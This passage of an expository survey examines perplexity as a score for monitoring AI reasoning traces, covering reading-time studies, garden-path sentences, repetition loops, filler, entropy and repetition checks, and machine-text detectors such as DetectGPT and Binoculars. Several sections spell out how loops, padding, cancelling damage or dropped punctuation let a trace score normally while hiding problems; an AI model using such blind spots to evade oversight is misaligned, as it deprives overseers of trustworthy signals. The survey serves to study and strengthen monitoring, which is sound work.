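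They then tested three families of neural models at many points during training, measuring how well each version's surprisals tracked reading time and how closely they matched those of n-gram models. The two measures rose and fell together. For gaze duration and bigram surprisals, the correlation between them was between 0.967 and 0.993, depending on the model family and on whether the readers read the Provo passages or a novel.

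The proposed mechanism depends on timing. Readers' eyes usually leave a word in under 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs 110 to 150 milliseconds to plan the movement to the next one. Recordings of brain activity suggest that people activate a word's representation 300 to 500 milliseconds after first seeing it, and fit it into the sentence later. Readers therefore often can't have finished working out how even the previous word fits by the time their eyes have to move.

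This evidence is correlational, and some other change during training could affect both measures. At their best, neural models also fit reading times slightly better than raw n-grams do, so word sequences probably aren't the whole explanation. Still, if the account is roughly right, gaze duration reflects an early and fairly shallow stage of reading. Michaelov and Levy make a similar point about the account's scope, and note that stronger models better predict some other measures of language processing. A scorer that matched eye movements as closely as possible would make little use of distant context, so it would be poorly suited to judging an argument.

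### Sentences that mislead the reader

Sentences like the one about the horse are called garden-path sentences because they lead people to assume the wrong grammatical structure. Surprisal theory began with these sentences, but they have become the hardest for it to explain.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give the example "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef". People assume that the girl is feeding the lamb until they reach "was" and realize that someone fed lamb to her. Writing "the girl who was fed the lamb" removes the ambiguity. In self-paced reading data from Huang and colleagues (2024), people took over 300 milliseconds longer on the critical word ("was" in this example) and the two after it when a sentence of this kind was ambiguous. GPT-2's surprisal for the same words was about 4 bits higher. On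 ordinary sentences in the experiment, each extra bit corresponded to about 2 milliseconds of extra reading time, so surprisal predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

One possible reason is that people can keep only a few interpretations in mind, while a language model can spread probability over many. If the correct interpretation still has some probability when the model reaches "was", the word's surprisal will be modest. Timkey and colleagues tested this with models that predict sentence structure along with words, varying the number of candidate structures a model kept after each word from 1 to 1,000. They trained 20 such models and compared them with Huang and colleagues' data from 2,000 participants on three types of garden-path sentence.

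Keeping fewer structures made the predicted delays longer, and they were longest when the models kept between 2 and 10. With only one structure, the models' analyses were so poor that the critical word fit badly in both the ambiguous and the clear version, so the difference between them shrank. But at every setting the predicted delays were far shorter than the human delays.

In a more extreme test, the researchers removed every structure compatible with the correct interpretation. This made the critical word ungrammatical under every structure the model had left, but its surprisal was still much too low. If people kept only a few structures in mind, models with that limit should also have best matched how people read ordinary sentences, but the match improved as the models kept more structures.

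Timkey and colleagues think a full account needs a second process, in which people notice a problem with the sentence and reanalyse it. They cite their earlier eye-tracking study, in which surprisal could explain the delay in trials where people didn't go back to reread at the critical word, but drastically underpredicted how often they went back.

Averaging surprisal over a whole trace would hide this difficulty almost completely. An extra 4 bits in a 1,000-token trace raises the average by 0.004 bits per token and the perplexity by about 0.3%. Traces in a clipped style may be especially prone to this difficulty because they can easily omit words and punctuation that prevent ambiguity. In the three sentence types that Timkey and colleagues studied, adding "who was", "that" or a comma removes the ambiguity.

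### Reading for an answer and reading again

In most of these experiments, people read a text once for general understanding. Someone checking a reasoning trace usually knows the question already, is looking for something in particular, and may reread the same passage several times. Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024) studied conditions closer to these in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking and Repeated Reading*.

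The eye-tracking data came from 360 native English speakers who read *Guardian* articles one paragraph at a time and answered a comprehension question after each paragraph. Half of them saw the question before reading the paragraph, and the other half saw it only afterwards. Everyone read ten articles, then reread the tenth and after that one of the first nine, with new questions both times. After exclusions, the data covered about 1.16 million readings of individual words, about 141,000 of them from repeated articles.

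The researchers tested 30 language models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and used the smallest, Pythia-70m, because its surprisals best fit the reading times.

The researchers first computed surprisal in the usual way, from the preceding words of the paragraph. Reading time still rose roughly linearly with surprisal in every condition. The effect was weaker among people who had seen the question in advance, and weaker on a second reading than on a first. In both cases, surprisal also improved predictions of reading time by less.

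Next they gave the model the same information as the participants. If surprisal theory is right and the model resembles a reader, this should have improved the fit. Putting the question before the paragraph made no significant difference. For repeated reading, they put a full copy of the paragraph before the paragraph itself. Surprisal then fell almost to zero throughout, and in nearly every test it did not significantly predict reading times.

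Instructions such as "You will now read the same paragraph again" did not help. The result was the same with larger models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and when other paragraphs separated the two copies. Gruteke Klein and colleagues think that the models memorise the first copy. Earlier work had identified a component that does this, called an induction head, which detects a repeated sequence and raises the probability of whatever came next the first time. People evidently don't memorise a paragraph this way, because on the second reading they still slowed down at words that would have been surprising on the first.

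The models could be at fault, in which case a different design or training method might fix the failure. It could also be a problem for the theory. Under the theory, context affects reading time only through surprisal, so a fuller description of the context should produce a better fit. Gruteke Klein and colleagues raise the further possibility that people skim passages that are irrelevant to what they want to know, which would make reading times short even for hard passages. This possibility matters a good deal for monitoring.

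Both findings affect how to interpret a trace's score. Scorers usually put the question before the trace, which makes sense for measuring how predictable the trace is as a response, but this experiment gives no reason to think that it makes the score a better measure of a reader's effort. When a trace restates the problem or copies an equation from an earlier line, the reference model may assign the second copy almost no surprisal, while a person still has to read it and check that nothing has changed.

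### From reading times to reasoning traces

The participants in these studies read encyclopedia-style articles, editorials, stories, news and a novel, all written by people for other people. The slope of a few milliseconds per bit describes how predictability affects reading within those texts. A trace full of private shorthand may fall well outside the range the studies covered. Gruteke Klein and colleagues, for example, excluded words with more than 20 bits of surprisal. Nonsense and invented vocabulary would probably slow readers down, but the published slopes don't show by how much, or at what point people would give up.

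The bigger problem is that the regressions predicted how long people looked at words, not whether they understood them. Comprehension questions, where the experiments included them, mostly served to keep people attentive. Oh and Schuler dropped anyone who answered three or fewer questions about the stories correctly, then analysed everyone else's reading times. A study could find a strong effect of surprisal even if every remaining participant understood the text equally well.

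To follow a chain of reasoning, readers must also connect sentences that may be far apart. Suppose a trace introduces x as the number of pens and, twenty lines later, starts using x for the price of one pen. Each sentence can be fluent, and the symbol is hardly surprising by then. A reader might go through the whole trace at normal speed and only afterwards realise that the conclusion doesn't follow. A missing step is even harder to detect with perplexity, because it has no tokens to score and can affect the score only by making the words after it less predictable.

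Some words complete a connection with something much earlier in the same sentence, such as a verb whose subject is several nouns back. In Oh and Schuler's analysis of the stories, surprisals from one of the three model families underestimated reading times for such words, and larger models underestimated them more. Retrieving the earlier word takes effort that the later word's predictability doesn't reflect. A mathematical argument may require a reader to retrieve a definition or an intermediate result from several pages back.

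High surprisal can also mislead. When a trace reaches an unexpected result, the words that state it will surprise readers and have low probability under the reference model. They may take a few milliseconds longer to read, but they could be the most useful words in the trace. Rewording them to lower the perplexity would be a mistake if it made the result vaguer.

A direct test would present the same reasoning in several wordings chosen to differ in perplexity, with errors planted in some of the traces. Participants would look for errors, and the researchers would record how often they found them and how long they took. If people found more errors in the same time when reading low-perplexity wordings, that would be good evidence for using perplexity as a measure of legibility. If they read those wordings faster but found no more errors, or found fewer, low perplexity would give little reassurance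 to someone monitoring the traces.

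## How repeated and damaged text scores

Half of that test needs no readers and takes much less work. Researchers take well-written text, damage it in a known way, and check whether perplexity rises. Most kinds of damage raise it, but repetition usually lowers it, and text that repeats in a loop can have far lower perplexity than normal prose.

### How loops lower perplexity

Researchers first ran into this problem when deciding how to generate text. A language model only supplies probabilities, so a program has to pick each token, and the obvious rule is to favour probable ones. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tried several rules with GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters). For each rule, the model wrote 5,000 continuations of web pages, each up to 200 tokens long. They then computed the same model's perplexity on the continuations, and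 counted a text as looping if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (keeps 16 candidate texts and returns the most probable) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy (always takes the most probable token) | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Random choice among the 40 likeliest tokens, at low temperature | 3.48 | 8.86% |
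| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus sampling (random choice among the likeliest tokens that together have 95% of the probability) | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Unrestricted random choice | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Human text scores in the middle, as expected from the earlier argument about typicality. Loops don't explain all the low scores, because beam search had the lowest perplexity of any method even though fewer than a third of its texts ended in a loop. Methods like beam search also tend to produce bland, generic writing.

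Holtzman and colleagues then repeated phrases by hand and found that each repetition made the next one more probable. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this effect with a model of similar size that they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources and gave each sentence to the model 100 times in a row. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further copies raised the average probability until it levelled off. This happened even with "sentences" made of random tokens, although the probability levelled off sooner for ordinary sentences, which start out more probable.

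The likely explanation is that models copy from earlier text. When Gruteke Klein and colleagues gave models a paragraph twice, this copying made surprisal fall almost to zero. For example, after "I love oranges", a model assigns a high probability to "oranges" the next time "I love" appears.

Predicting that earlier words will recur is often correct, because real text reuses names and set phrases. In the human text that *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) examined, 49% of tokens had already appeared in the preceding 128 words. The paper's model predicted such a token 62% of the time, so it exaggerated a real tendency. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, attribute the exaggeration to repetition in the training data. They found that looping correlates strongly with this repetition and drops sharply if training partly stops the model from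 attending to repeated words. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that transcribe documents, also concludes that the rule for picking tokens isn't the only cause.

A reference model can easily predict repeated text even if another model wrote it, because the earlier copies are in its context. Suppose a policy gets stuck in a loop and writes a 20-token phrase ten times. The first copy averages 3 nats per token, or 60 nats in total. The other nine average 0.05 nats per token, or 1 nat each. The passage therefore has 69 nats over 200 tokens, an average of 0.345 and a perplexity of 1.4. Ordinary prose at 2.5 nats per token has a perplexity of 12.2. If the loop made up the last fifth of an otherwise ordinary 1,000-token trace, the perplexity of the whole trace would be 7.9.

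Xu and colleagues also found a way to weaken the effect. They fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty that taught it to lower the probability of each further copy. Its perplexity on normal text did not get worse. A reference model trained this way might score loops as less natural, but Xu and colleagues tested the method only for generating text.

### Repeating good text on purpose

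Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (PLM stands for "pretrained language model"), used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 passages, averaging 87 tokens each, from well-rated Wikipedia articles. They then repeated the end of each passage and scored it again.

| Tokens repeated | Extra copies | Mean perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
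|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 412 | – |
| Last 1 | 1 | 235 | 70% |
| Last 1 | 3 | 88 | 25% |
| Last 5 | 1 | 50 | 39% |
| Last 5 | 3 | 22 | 1% |
| Last 10 | 1 | 36 | 2% |
| Last 10 | 12 | 4.8 | 0% |

The means exaggerate the problem for short repeats. Repeating the last token once lowered the mean perplexity from 412 to 235, but it raised perplexity for 70% of the passages, as it should. The original scores had a standard deviation of 3,546, so a few passages with enormous perplexities dominated the mean, and adding one easily predicted token probably lowered their scores a lot. The problem is clearer for longer repeats, since adding a second copy of the last ten tokens lowered perplexity for nearly every passage.

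Wang and colleagues also object that short texts score badly. Most passages under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. Two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 when scored separately, but 60.6 when joined, because the opening words of the second sentence then had the first sentence as context. Whole reasoning traces are usually long enough to avoid this problem, but single steps may not be.

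The other complaint concerns punctuation. Removing the final mark from each passage raised mean perplexity from 169 to 280, and removing all the marks raised it to 690. (The baseline differs from the one in the table because this test included passages that the table's test left out.) Removing the final mark had the largest effect in short sentences, and one missing full stop would hardly change the average over a 1,000-token trace. But a policy that stopped punctuating altogether could raise the perplexity of its traces several times over without changing any words.

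The paper assumes that if perplexity measured quality, passages of equal quality would have roughly equal perplexity. This assumption is too strict, because one sentence can contain more unexpected information than another that is equally good. The repetition test avoids this problem by comparing each passage with a damaged copy of itself.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, ran a similar test on 1,000 longer Wikipedia paragraphs of around 256 tokens each. They added copies of each paragraph's last four tokens to its end. GPT-2 Large's perplexity fell from 21.8 to 15.5 with ten copies and to 8.1 with thirty. A version of perplexity computed with RoBERTa, a masked-word model like BERT, also fell, so the problem isn't limited to models that predict from left to right.

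Newer reference models still have this problem. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) altered the internal activations of several models to push their writing toward topics such as yoga or coffee. Strong pushes made the models repeat themselves, as in a sentence about a favourite song that ended in a string of "Yoga Yoga Yoga". The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B rate the coherence of each output and computed perplexity under the same model. The coherence ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.71 and 0.94, depending on which model had written the text, but perplexity did not track coherence.

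Bhalla and colleagues suggest that repetition is the reason, because a token that has already appeared 20 times is easy to predict. They did not test this by separating the looping outputs from the rest. One model gave useful coherence ratings when asked, but its token probabilities were a poor guide to coherence in the same texts. A better reference model may therefore not be enough if the problem is that the score averages token probabilities.

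### Damage that raises perplexity

Perplexity did much better in 17 other tests by He and colleagues, each of which damaged Wikipedia paragraphs in a different way. To pass, the score had to get steadily worse as the damage increased, and GPT-2 perplexity passed all 17. Some tests broke the grammar, for example by dropping words, removing articles and prepositions, swapping neighbouring words, or swapping the two halves of a sentence. One doubled random words, as in "went to to the office", and the result fits the finding that perplexity usually rises for a small stutter.

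Other tests damaged the meaning of the text but left most of the grammar intact. The researchers shuffled sentences, replaced some with irrelevant ones, negated statements, and swapped names, nouns or verbs. Perplexity rose in these tests too. It did better on shuffled sentences than two versions of MAUVE, which compares whole collections of text, so the researchers recommend using the two measures together.

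Perplexity was weakest at detecting truncation. Cutting the end off a paragraph raised perplexity only slightly, because missing words, like missing steps, add nothing to the score. A trace that stops just before its conclusion could therefore score almost as well as a complete one.

These tests were also easier than monitoring. The researchers could compare each damaged paragraph with its clean version, so even a small rise in perplexity counted as a pass. Monitoring offers no clean version for comparison, and perplexity may differ much more between two sound traces on different problems than between a sound trace and a copy with one statement negated. The tests show that damage raises perplexity on average, but not that a threshold would separate damaged traces from sound ones.

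Nonsense made of common phrases is an exception, because it can have lower perplexity than real text. He et al. strung together common four-token phrases at random, producing text such as "in the middle of the site of the the course of the". Perplexity was 4.5 when they drew from the ten most common phrases and 18.2 when they drew from the 100 most common, compared with 25.6 for real paragraphs. The last token of each phrase is easy to predict from the ones before it, which offsets the less predictable tokens where one phrase meets the next.

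Franca and Tong also built a generator that draws 512 tokens at random from the 5,000 most common, weighted by frequency, then copies the whole sequence to make a text of 1,024. These texts had a perplexity of 40.8, lower than that of text from several trained models in the same comparison. The exact copy lowers the average enough to hide how improbable the random tokens are. If the reference model predicted the copy perfectly, the first half alone would have a perplexity of 40.8 squared, or about 1,665.

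Opposite kinds of damage can also cancel out in a reasoning trace's perplexity. Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens at 2.5 nats each, and 100 of them are replaced with nonsense at 10 nats and another 306 with the later copies of a loop at 0.05 nats. The average is still 2.5 nats and the perplexity still 12.2, although about two-fifths of the trace is now nonsense or repetition. A plot of surprisal along the trace would show the nonsense as a tall spike and the loop as a long flat stretch near zero.

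### Adding word entropy and four-gram repetition

Researchers who build diffusion language models have had to deal with loops because they rely heavily on this kind of score. The exact probability of a text under a diffusion model is generally too hard to compute, so they score generated samples with a conventional model, usually GPT-2 Large, and call the result generative perplexity. Many now also report one or two measures of variety to guard against loops.

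*RangeSWA* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks. One is word entropy, the word-frequency measure mentioned earlier, and the other is four-gram repetition, the share of four-word sequences that repeat. The ten-copy loop above would fail both. If the 20 tokens in each copy are all different, the loop's word entropy is the logarithm of 20, or 3.0 nats, compared with around 5.5 for long English web documents. Only 20 of its 197 four-token sequences are distinct, so about 90% are repeats.

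The paper is about making diffusion models write texts longer than those they trained on. Here are some of its results for two models trained on 1,024 tokens and asked for about 8,000:

| Model and method | Perplexity | Word entropy | Four-gram repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF-B, unmodified | 1.36 | 0.94 | 42.6% |
| ELF-B with RangeSWA | 18.37 | 5.63 | 6.2% |
| ELF-M, unmodified | 3.84 | 0.80 | 95.1% |
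| ELF-M with RangeSWA | 32.13 | 6.21 | 1.2% |

On perplexity alone, the unmodified models would easily score best. To rule them out, Guo and colleagues mark the result for any set of ELF samples with a mean word entropy below 5 and exclude it when picking the best score. They set no threshold for four-gram repetition, so readers have to judge that for themselves.

The threshold of 5 would need adjusting for reasoning traces. A text can reach a word entropy of 5 nats only with at least 149 different words, since the natural logarithm of 148 is just under 5. A short algebraic solution may use far fewer. In a *RangeSWA* test with shorter texts, even the human-written continuations had an entropy of only 4.28. For traces, it would be better to take both limits from human solutions of similar length to similar problems.

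In the October 2026 version of their paper, Franca and Tong argue that perplexity and word entropy together are still too easy to satisfy. Their copying generator has a word entropy of 5.20, and the cycle of 400 common tokens described earlier scores even higher, so both would pass a threshold of 5. Measuring four-gram repetition would detect both, because in 1,024 tokens the cycle repeats about 61% of its four-token sequences and the copying generator repeats about half.

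Similarity between texts is harder to detect than repetition within one, because word entropy and four-gram repetition are computed on one text at a time. Among the trained models that Franca and Tong compared on web text, a diffusion model called CoBit-M had the lowest perplexity, at 19.3. Its word entropy was 5.39, close to the 5.48 of human text. But its samples closely resembled one another, and it had the worst average rank of the trained models across six measures of similarity to human text. To detect this problem, Franca and Tong suggest lining up many samples and computing the entropy of the tokens at each position, which is zero if all the samples are identical.

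They also recommend replacing perplexity with an AI judge that compares texts in pairs, while keeping the measures of variety. Three of the four judges they tried ranked all four of their crude generators below every trained model. The fourth called so many pairs a tie that its rankings meant little. Perplexity was attractive because it avoided the cost of an AI judge and the dependence on a particular one, and this recommendation brings both back.

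### Filler and needless rechecking

Reasoning traces can repeat the same content in different words. Suppose the trace about the pens has reached 12 dollars and continues: "Let me make sure. Four times three is twelve. Adding up the pens one at a time gives the same total." No four-word sequence occurs twice, and the new wording may even raise the word entropy. The content is highly predictable because the answer is already in the context. If 500 tokens of this at 1.5 nats per token were added to a 500-token trace at 2.5 nats per token, perplexity would drop from 12.2 to 7.4. All three measures could look normal even though half the trace adds nothing to the solution.

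Fluent filler should behave the same way. Sentences such as "This is an interesting problem, and there are several ways to approach it" are common in training data, so a reference model can usually predict them easily. This follows from how the measures work, but none of these experiments tested it on reasoning traces. The nearest example is a 1,679-word sample in the *RangeSWA* paper that Guo and colleagues describe as repeated generic advice about blogging. Only 4.95% of its four-word sequences were repeats, and its word entropy was 4.91, barely under the threshold. Its perplexity was 19.2, better than the 27.5 of the sample they preferred.

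Four-gram repetition can also be high in good writing. A proof that checks ten cases may use the same sentence for each and change only the number. A careful writer might do this on purpose to make the cases easy to compare, but the measure would count most of the wording as repeated. Varying the wording would lower the repetition score but make the proof harder to follow.

Franca and Tong advise researchers to confirm that any proposed measure ranks crude generators last before relying on it. A similar check for traces would make two altered versions of each sound trace, one padded with reworded rechecks and the other with its case-by-case wording varied for no reason. If the padded version scores better than the original, the combination of measures needs another component, perhaps a judge that marks which steps the answer depends on.

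## Why machine-written text scores lower than human prose

Fluent, sensible machine-written text usually has lower perplexity than human writing on the same subject, even when it contains no loops or padding. *A Tale of Two Structures* (2025) reports that a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT's answers with human ones found this. Most of the later evidence comes from efforts to detect machine-written text, for instance in student essays. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, uses the difference for detection and measures perplexity with five reference models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. It attributes the gap to overlap between the reference models' training data and that of current generators, but there is better evidence for other causes.

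### The size of the gap

In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) collected Czech texts and had GPT-4o write counterparts, such as an article on the same topic as each Wikipedia article. They scored both sets with Llama 3.2 1B, a small base model, and excluded the first 50 tokens of each text from the average so that every scored token had some context. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) scored 200 samples from M4, a standard collection of human and machine texts.

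*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying reasoning traces. It compares 224 exam answers by high-school students with 224 answers to the same 14 mathematics problems by language models imitating students.

| Texts | Reference model | Human perplexity | Machine perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech press and books | Llama 3.2 1B | 27.1 | 8.5 |
| Czech online news | Llama 3.2 1B | 16.8 | 6.6 |
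| Czech Wikipedia | Llama 3.2 1B | 11.0 | 5.3 |
| M4 samples | GPT-2 | 40.0 | 30.2 |
| Steps in mathematics answers | Qwen3-8B | 90.0 | 16.6 |
| The same steps | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.4 | 11.2 |
| The same steps | InternLM3-8B | 10.6 | 6.5 |

(The Czech figures are exponentials of the average surprisals that Al Ali and colleagues report.)

Machine-written text always has the lower average perplexity, but how useful the gap is for judging a single text varies. In the Czech press texts, the two averages are about four standard deviations apart, so few scores overlap. In the M4 samples, the difference between the averages is smaller than the standard deviation of either group.

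The mathematics comparison covers only the parts of answers that lost marks, so it doesn't show how correct reasoning would score. Mao and colleagues also tested whether the students' untidy presentation explained the gap, by having the steps rewritten in a standard format. This raised human perplexity from 25.4 to 400.8 under the Llama model instead of lowering it, so they conclude that surface style isn't the cause. But such a large rise is hard to explain if the content stayed the same. The rewriting may have changed the steps in some other way, so the test is weak evidence about style.

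### Low temperature and truncated sampling

The rule for picking tokens can produce the whole gap. Most systems adjust the model's probabilities before sampling, often by setting a temperature below 1, which raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the earlier language, where A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, a temperature of 0.5 raises A's probability to 0.73 and lowers those of C and D to 0.05 each. The output's perplexity under the original probabilities drops from 3.36 to 2.57. Truncation has a similar effect. If the sampler instead discards C and D, perplexity drops to 2.52.

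*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) compared the perplexity of 2,000 human-written English texts from 11 domains with that of texts the base model Llama-3.2-3B generated from matching prompts under 37 sampling settings. The human texts had an average perplexity of 14.3. The machine texts averaged 2.6 at a temperature of 0.5, 4.1 at 0.7, 11.1 at 0.9 and 38.1 at 1. Sampling from only the ten most likely tokens gave 5.0, and sampling from only the most likely tokens that together have 90% of the probability gave 10.4.

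Some of these averages are erratic. Keeping the 50 most likely tokens gave 16.0, while keeping 75 gave 9.6, probably because a few texts with very high perplexities dominate the mean. But the effect of temperature is much larger than this noise, and changing it can make the same model's text score above or below human text. Anyone comparing traces from two checkpoints should therefore use the same sampling settings for both.

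### Post-training

Training a base model to be a helpful assistant narrows the range of things it is likely to write. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this with the branching factor, the exponential of a model's own entropy per token. Post-training typically made the branching factor 2 to 5 times smaller. At the start of a response, it could fall by as much as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. Writing out a chain of thought extended the narrowing to later positions.

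If the divergence from the reference model stayed fixed, a threefold drop in the branching factor would cut perplexity to a third. But narrowing a model's distribution usually increases the divergence, so perplexity should fall by less. The paper suggests that post-training steers models toward low-entropy text that the base model could already produce. Such text would have low perplexity under a base model used as the reference.

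Post-training also affects how detectors classify a model's text. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that two commercial detectors mostly classified base-model text as human, but not text from the instruction-tuned versions.

### Specific and unexpected detail

People write about things that a language model cannot predict. Someone describing a holiday might mention that the ferry was two hours late and that a stranger shared a bag of plums. A model asked for a holiday story can draw only on its prompt and training, and the most likely details are those that appear in many such stories.

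This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three models rewrite people's personal narratives, so the events still came from people even though much of the wording was machine-written. The originals had an average perplexity of 22.8 under the smallest GPT-2. Rewriting lowered it to 17.7 with GPT-5.4, 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, reductions of 4% to 23%. Czech texts that GPT-4o wrote itself had 52% to 69% lower perplexity than the human ones. Some of the difference between these reductions may come from who supplied the content, but the languages, genres and reference models also differ. The rewrites may also have removed some details.

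Vocabulary may be another reason. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compared four ChatGPT models with 240 human writers on six measures. The models differed from people on all six, and the two newest differed most. But machine text doesn't always have less variety. In the M4 samples, the machine texts were more predictable to GPT-2 but harder to compress with an ordinary program, which *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* attributes to a wider vocabulary. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) found the opposite, with machine text easier to compress. Compression needs no scoring model, but it can't yet replace one because these results conflict.

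The gap also depends on the kind of generator. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) reports that text from diffusion language models has more human-like perplexity than text from conventional ones.

### DetectGPT

The simplest detector labels a text as machine-written if its average log-probability is above a threshold. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) instead compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself. It relies on the hypothesis that almost any small rewrite of a model's own text makes it less probable under that model, while a small rewrite of human text may make it more or less probable.

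The method masks random two-word spans until it has hidden about 15% of the words, and a second model fills in the gaps. After producing many such rewrites (100 in the main experiments), it computes

$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\left[\log p(\tilde x)\right]$$

where x is the original, x̃ is a rewrite and p is the model suspected of writing the text. Suppose a passage has a log-probability of −200 and three rewrites have −214, −209 and −217. The average drop is 13.3, which suggests that the model wrote it. If a second passage has −260 and its rewrites have −255, −266 and −258, the difference is close to zero, as expected for human text. The final score divides d by a measure of how much the rewrites' log-probabilities vary.

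Log-probability can be pictured as height in a landscape where passages with similar meanings are close together. A model's own text tends to be near the top of a hill, so a step in any direction leads down, while human text is more often on a slope. Mitchell and colleagues show that d approximates the curvature of the landscape around the passage, hence the phrase "probability curvature" in their paper's subtitle.

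*DetectGPT* reports accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On news articles written by the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT reached 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of its type and 0.77 for plain log-probability. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) replaced DetectGPT's whole-passage rewrites with a comparison at each token, so the detector no longer had to score the text repeatedly.

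The machine texts in this experiment came from unmodified sampling, so a low temperature can't explain why plain log-probability worked as well as it did. Because the machine texts came from the scoring model, they had no divergence from it, while the human texts had some. In Dubois and colleagues' comparison, unmodified samples scored higher than human text. Both results are possible because a model's entropy can be above or below the average surprisal of a particular set of human texts.

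### Binoculars

Plain perplexity can be misleading when text is scored without the prompt that produced it. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer was ordinary for that request, but without the prompt, a detector assigns a very low probability to "capybara" and "astrophysics" appearing in the same passage. The answer's log-perplexity was 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text.

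Their detector, Binoculars, divides the text's log-perplexity by an estimate of how surprising a machine's continuation would have been at the same points. It uses two closely related models, q and r, with the same tokenizer:

$$B(x)=\frac{\sum_t -\log q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t\sum_v r(v\mid x_{<t})\left[-\log q(v\mid x_{<t})\right]}$$

The numerator is the total surprisal of the actual tokens under q. For the denominator, the formula averages q's surprisal over every token v that could come next, weighting each by its probability under r. If both models use the probabilities from the four-token language, the denominator at one position is 1.75 bits. An A there has a surprisal of 1 bit, which gives a ratio of 0.57, and a B gives a ratio of 1.14.

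If q and r were the same model, the denominator would be the model's entropy at each position. A ratio of 1 would then mean that surprisal matches entropy on average, which is close to the typicality condition proposed for natural text. Using Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, Hans and colleagues found that human text averages around 1. They labelled anything below 0.901 as machine-written. The capybara passage scored 0.73, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-written.

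In tests on news, creative writing and student essays, Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human ones. It also detected about 90% of GPT-4's responses to a varied set of instructions. Asking a Llama model to write like a pirate lowered the detection rate by only 1%.

### How these detectors fare against newer text

Later tests show that this accuracy depends heavily on how the text was generated. Dubois and colleagues gave Binoculars favourable conditions by using the generating model and its instruction-tuned version as the pair. Its AUROC was 0.99 at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 and 0.94 at 0.9, then fell to 0.02 at 1.1. A mild penalty on reusing earlier tokens also lowered the AUROC to 0.07. Values this far below 0.5 mean that the ratio still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but machine text scored as more human than human text.

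*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reports an AUROC of 0.217 for Binoculars on the M4 samples, although the machine-written texts in those samples had lower GPT-2 perplexity than the human ones, as usual. Hans and colleagues had reported good results for Binoculars on texts from the same collection. A different pair of models or a reversed sign could explain the discrepancy, and 200 samples are too few to show that the method generally fails.

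Text written by machines, including reasoning models, can also have higher perplexity than human prose. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) tested plain log-probability on passages that DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, had written from scratch, polished or rewritten. The AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.35, so R1's text was usually less predictable than the human text. The test used finished passages, not reasoning traces.

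Commercial detectors may have stopped depending on perplexity. Al Ali and colleagues tested one called Plagramme, which classified at least 93% of texts correctly in most of their Czech collections. Among human texts and among machine texts separately, its output correlated only very weakly with average surprisal. A modern detector's success is therefore not evidence that a perplexity gap still exists.

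### Essays by non-native writers

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as machine-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

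To test whether word choice was responsible, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' vocabulary sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose and the share flagged as machine-written fell to 12%, even though a machine had now helped to write them. Simplifying the American essays' vocabulary lowered their perplexity and raised the share flagged to 57%. Detection of ChatGPT's own college admission essays also fell, from 100% to 13%, when it revised them to use "literary language".

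Hans and colleagues replied by testing Binoculars on essays from a website where learners of English seek feedback. It correctly classified 99.67% of the essays as human, and the result was the same for versions with corrected grammar.

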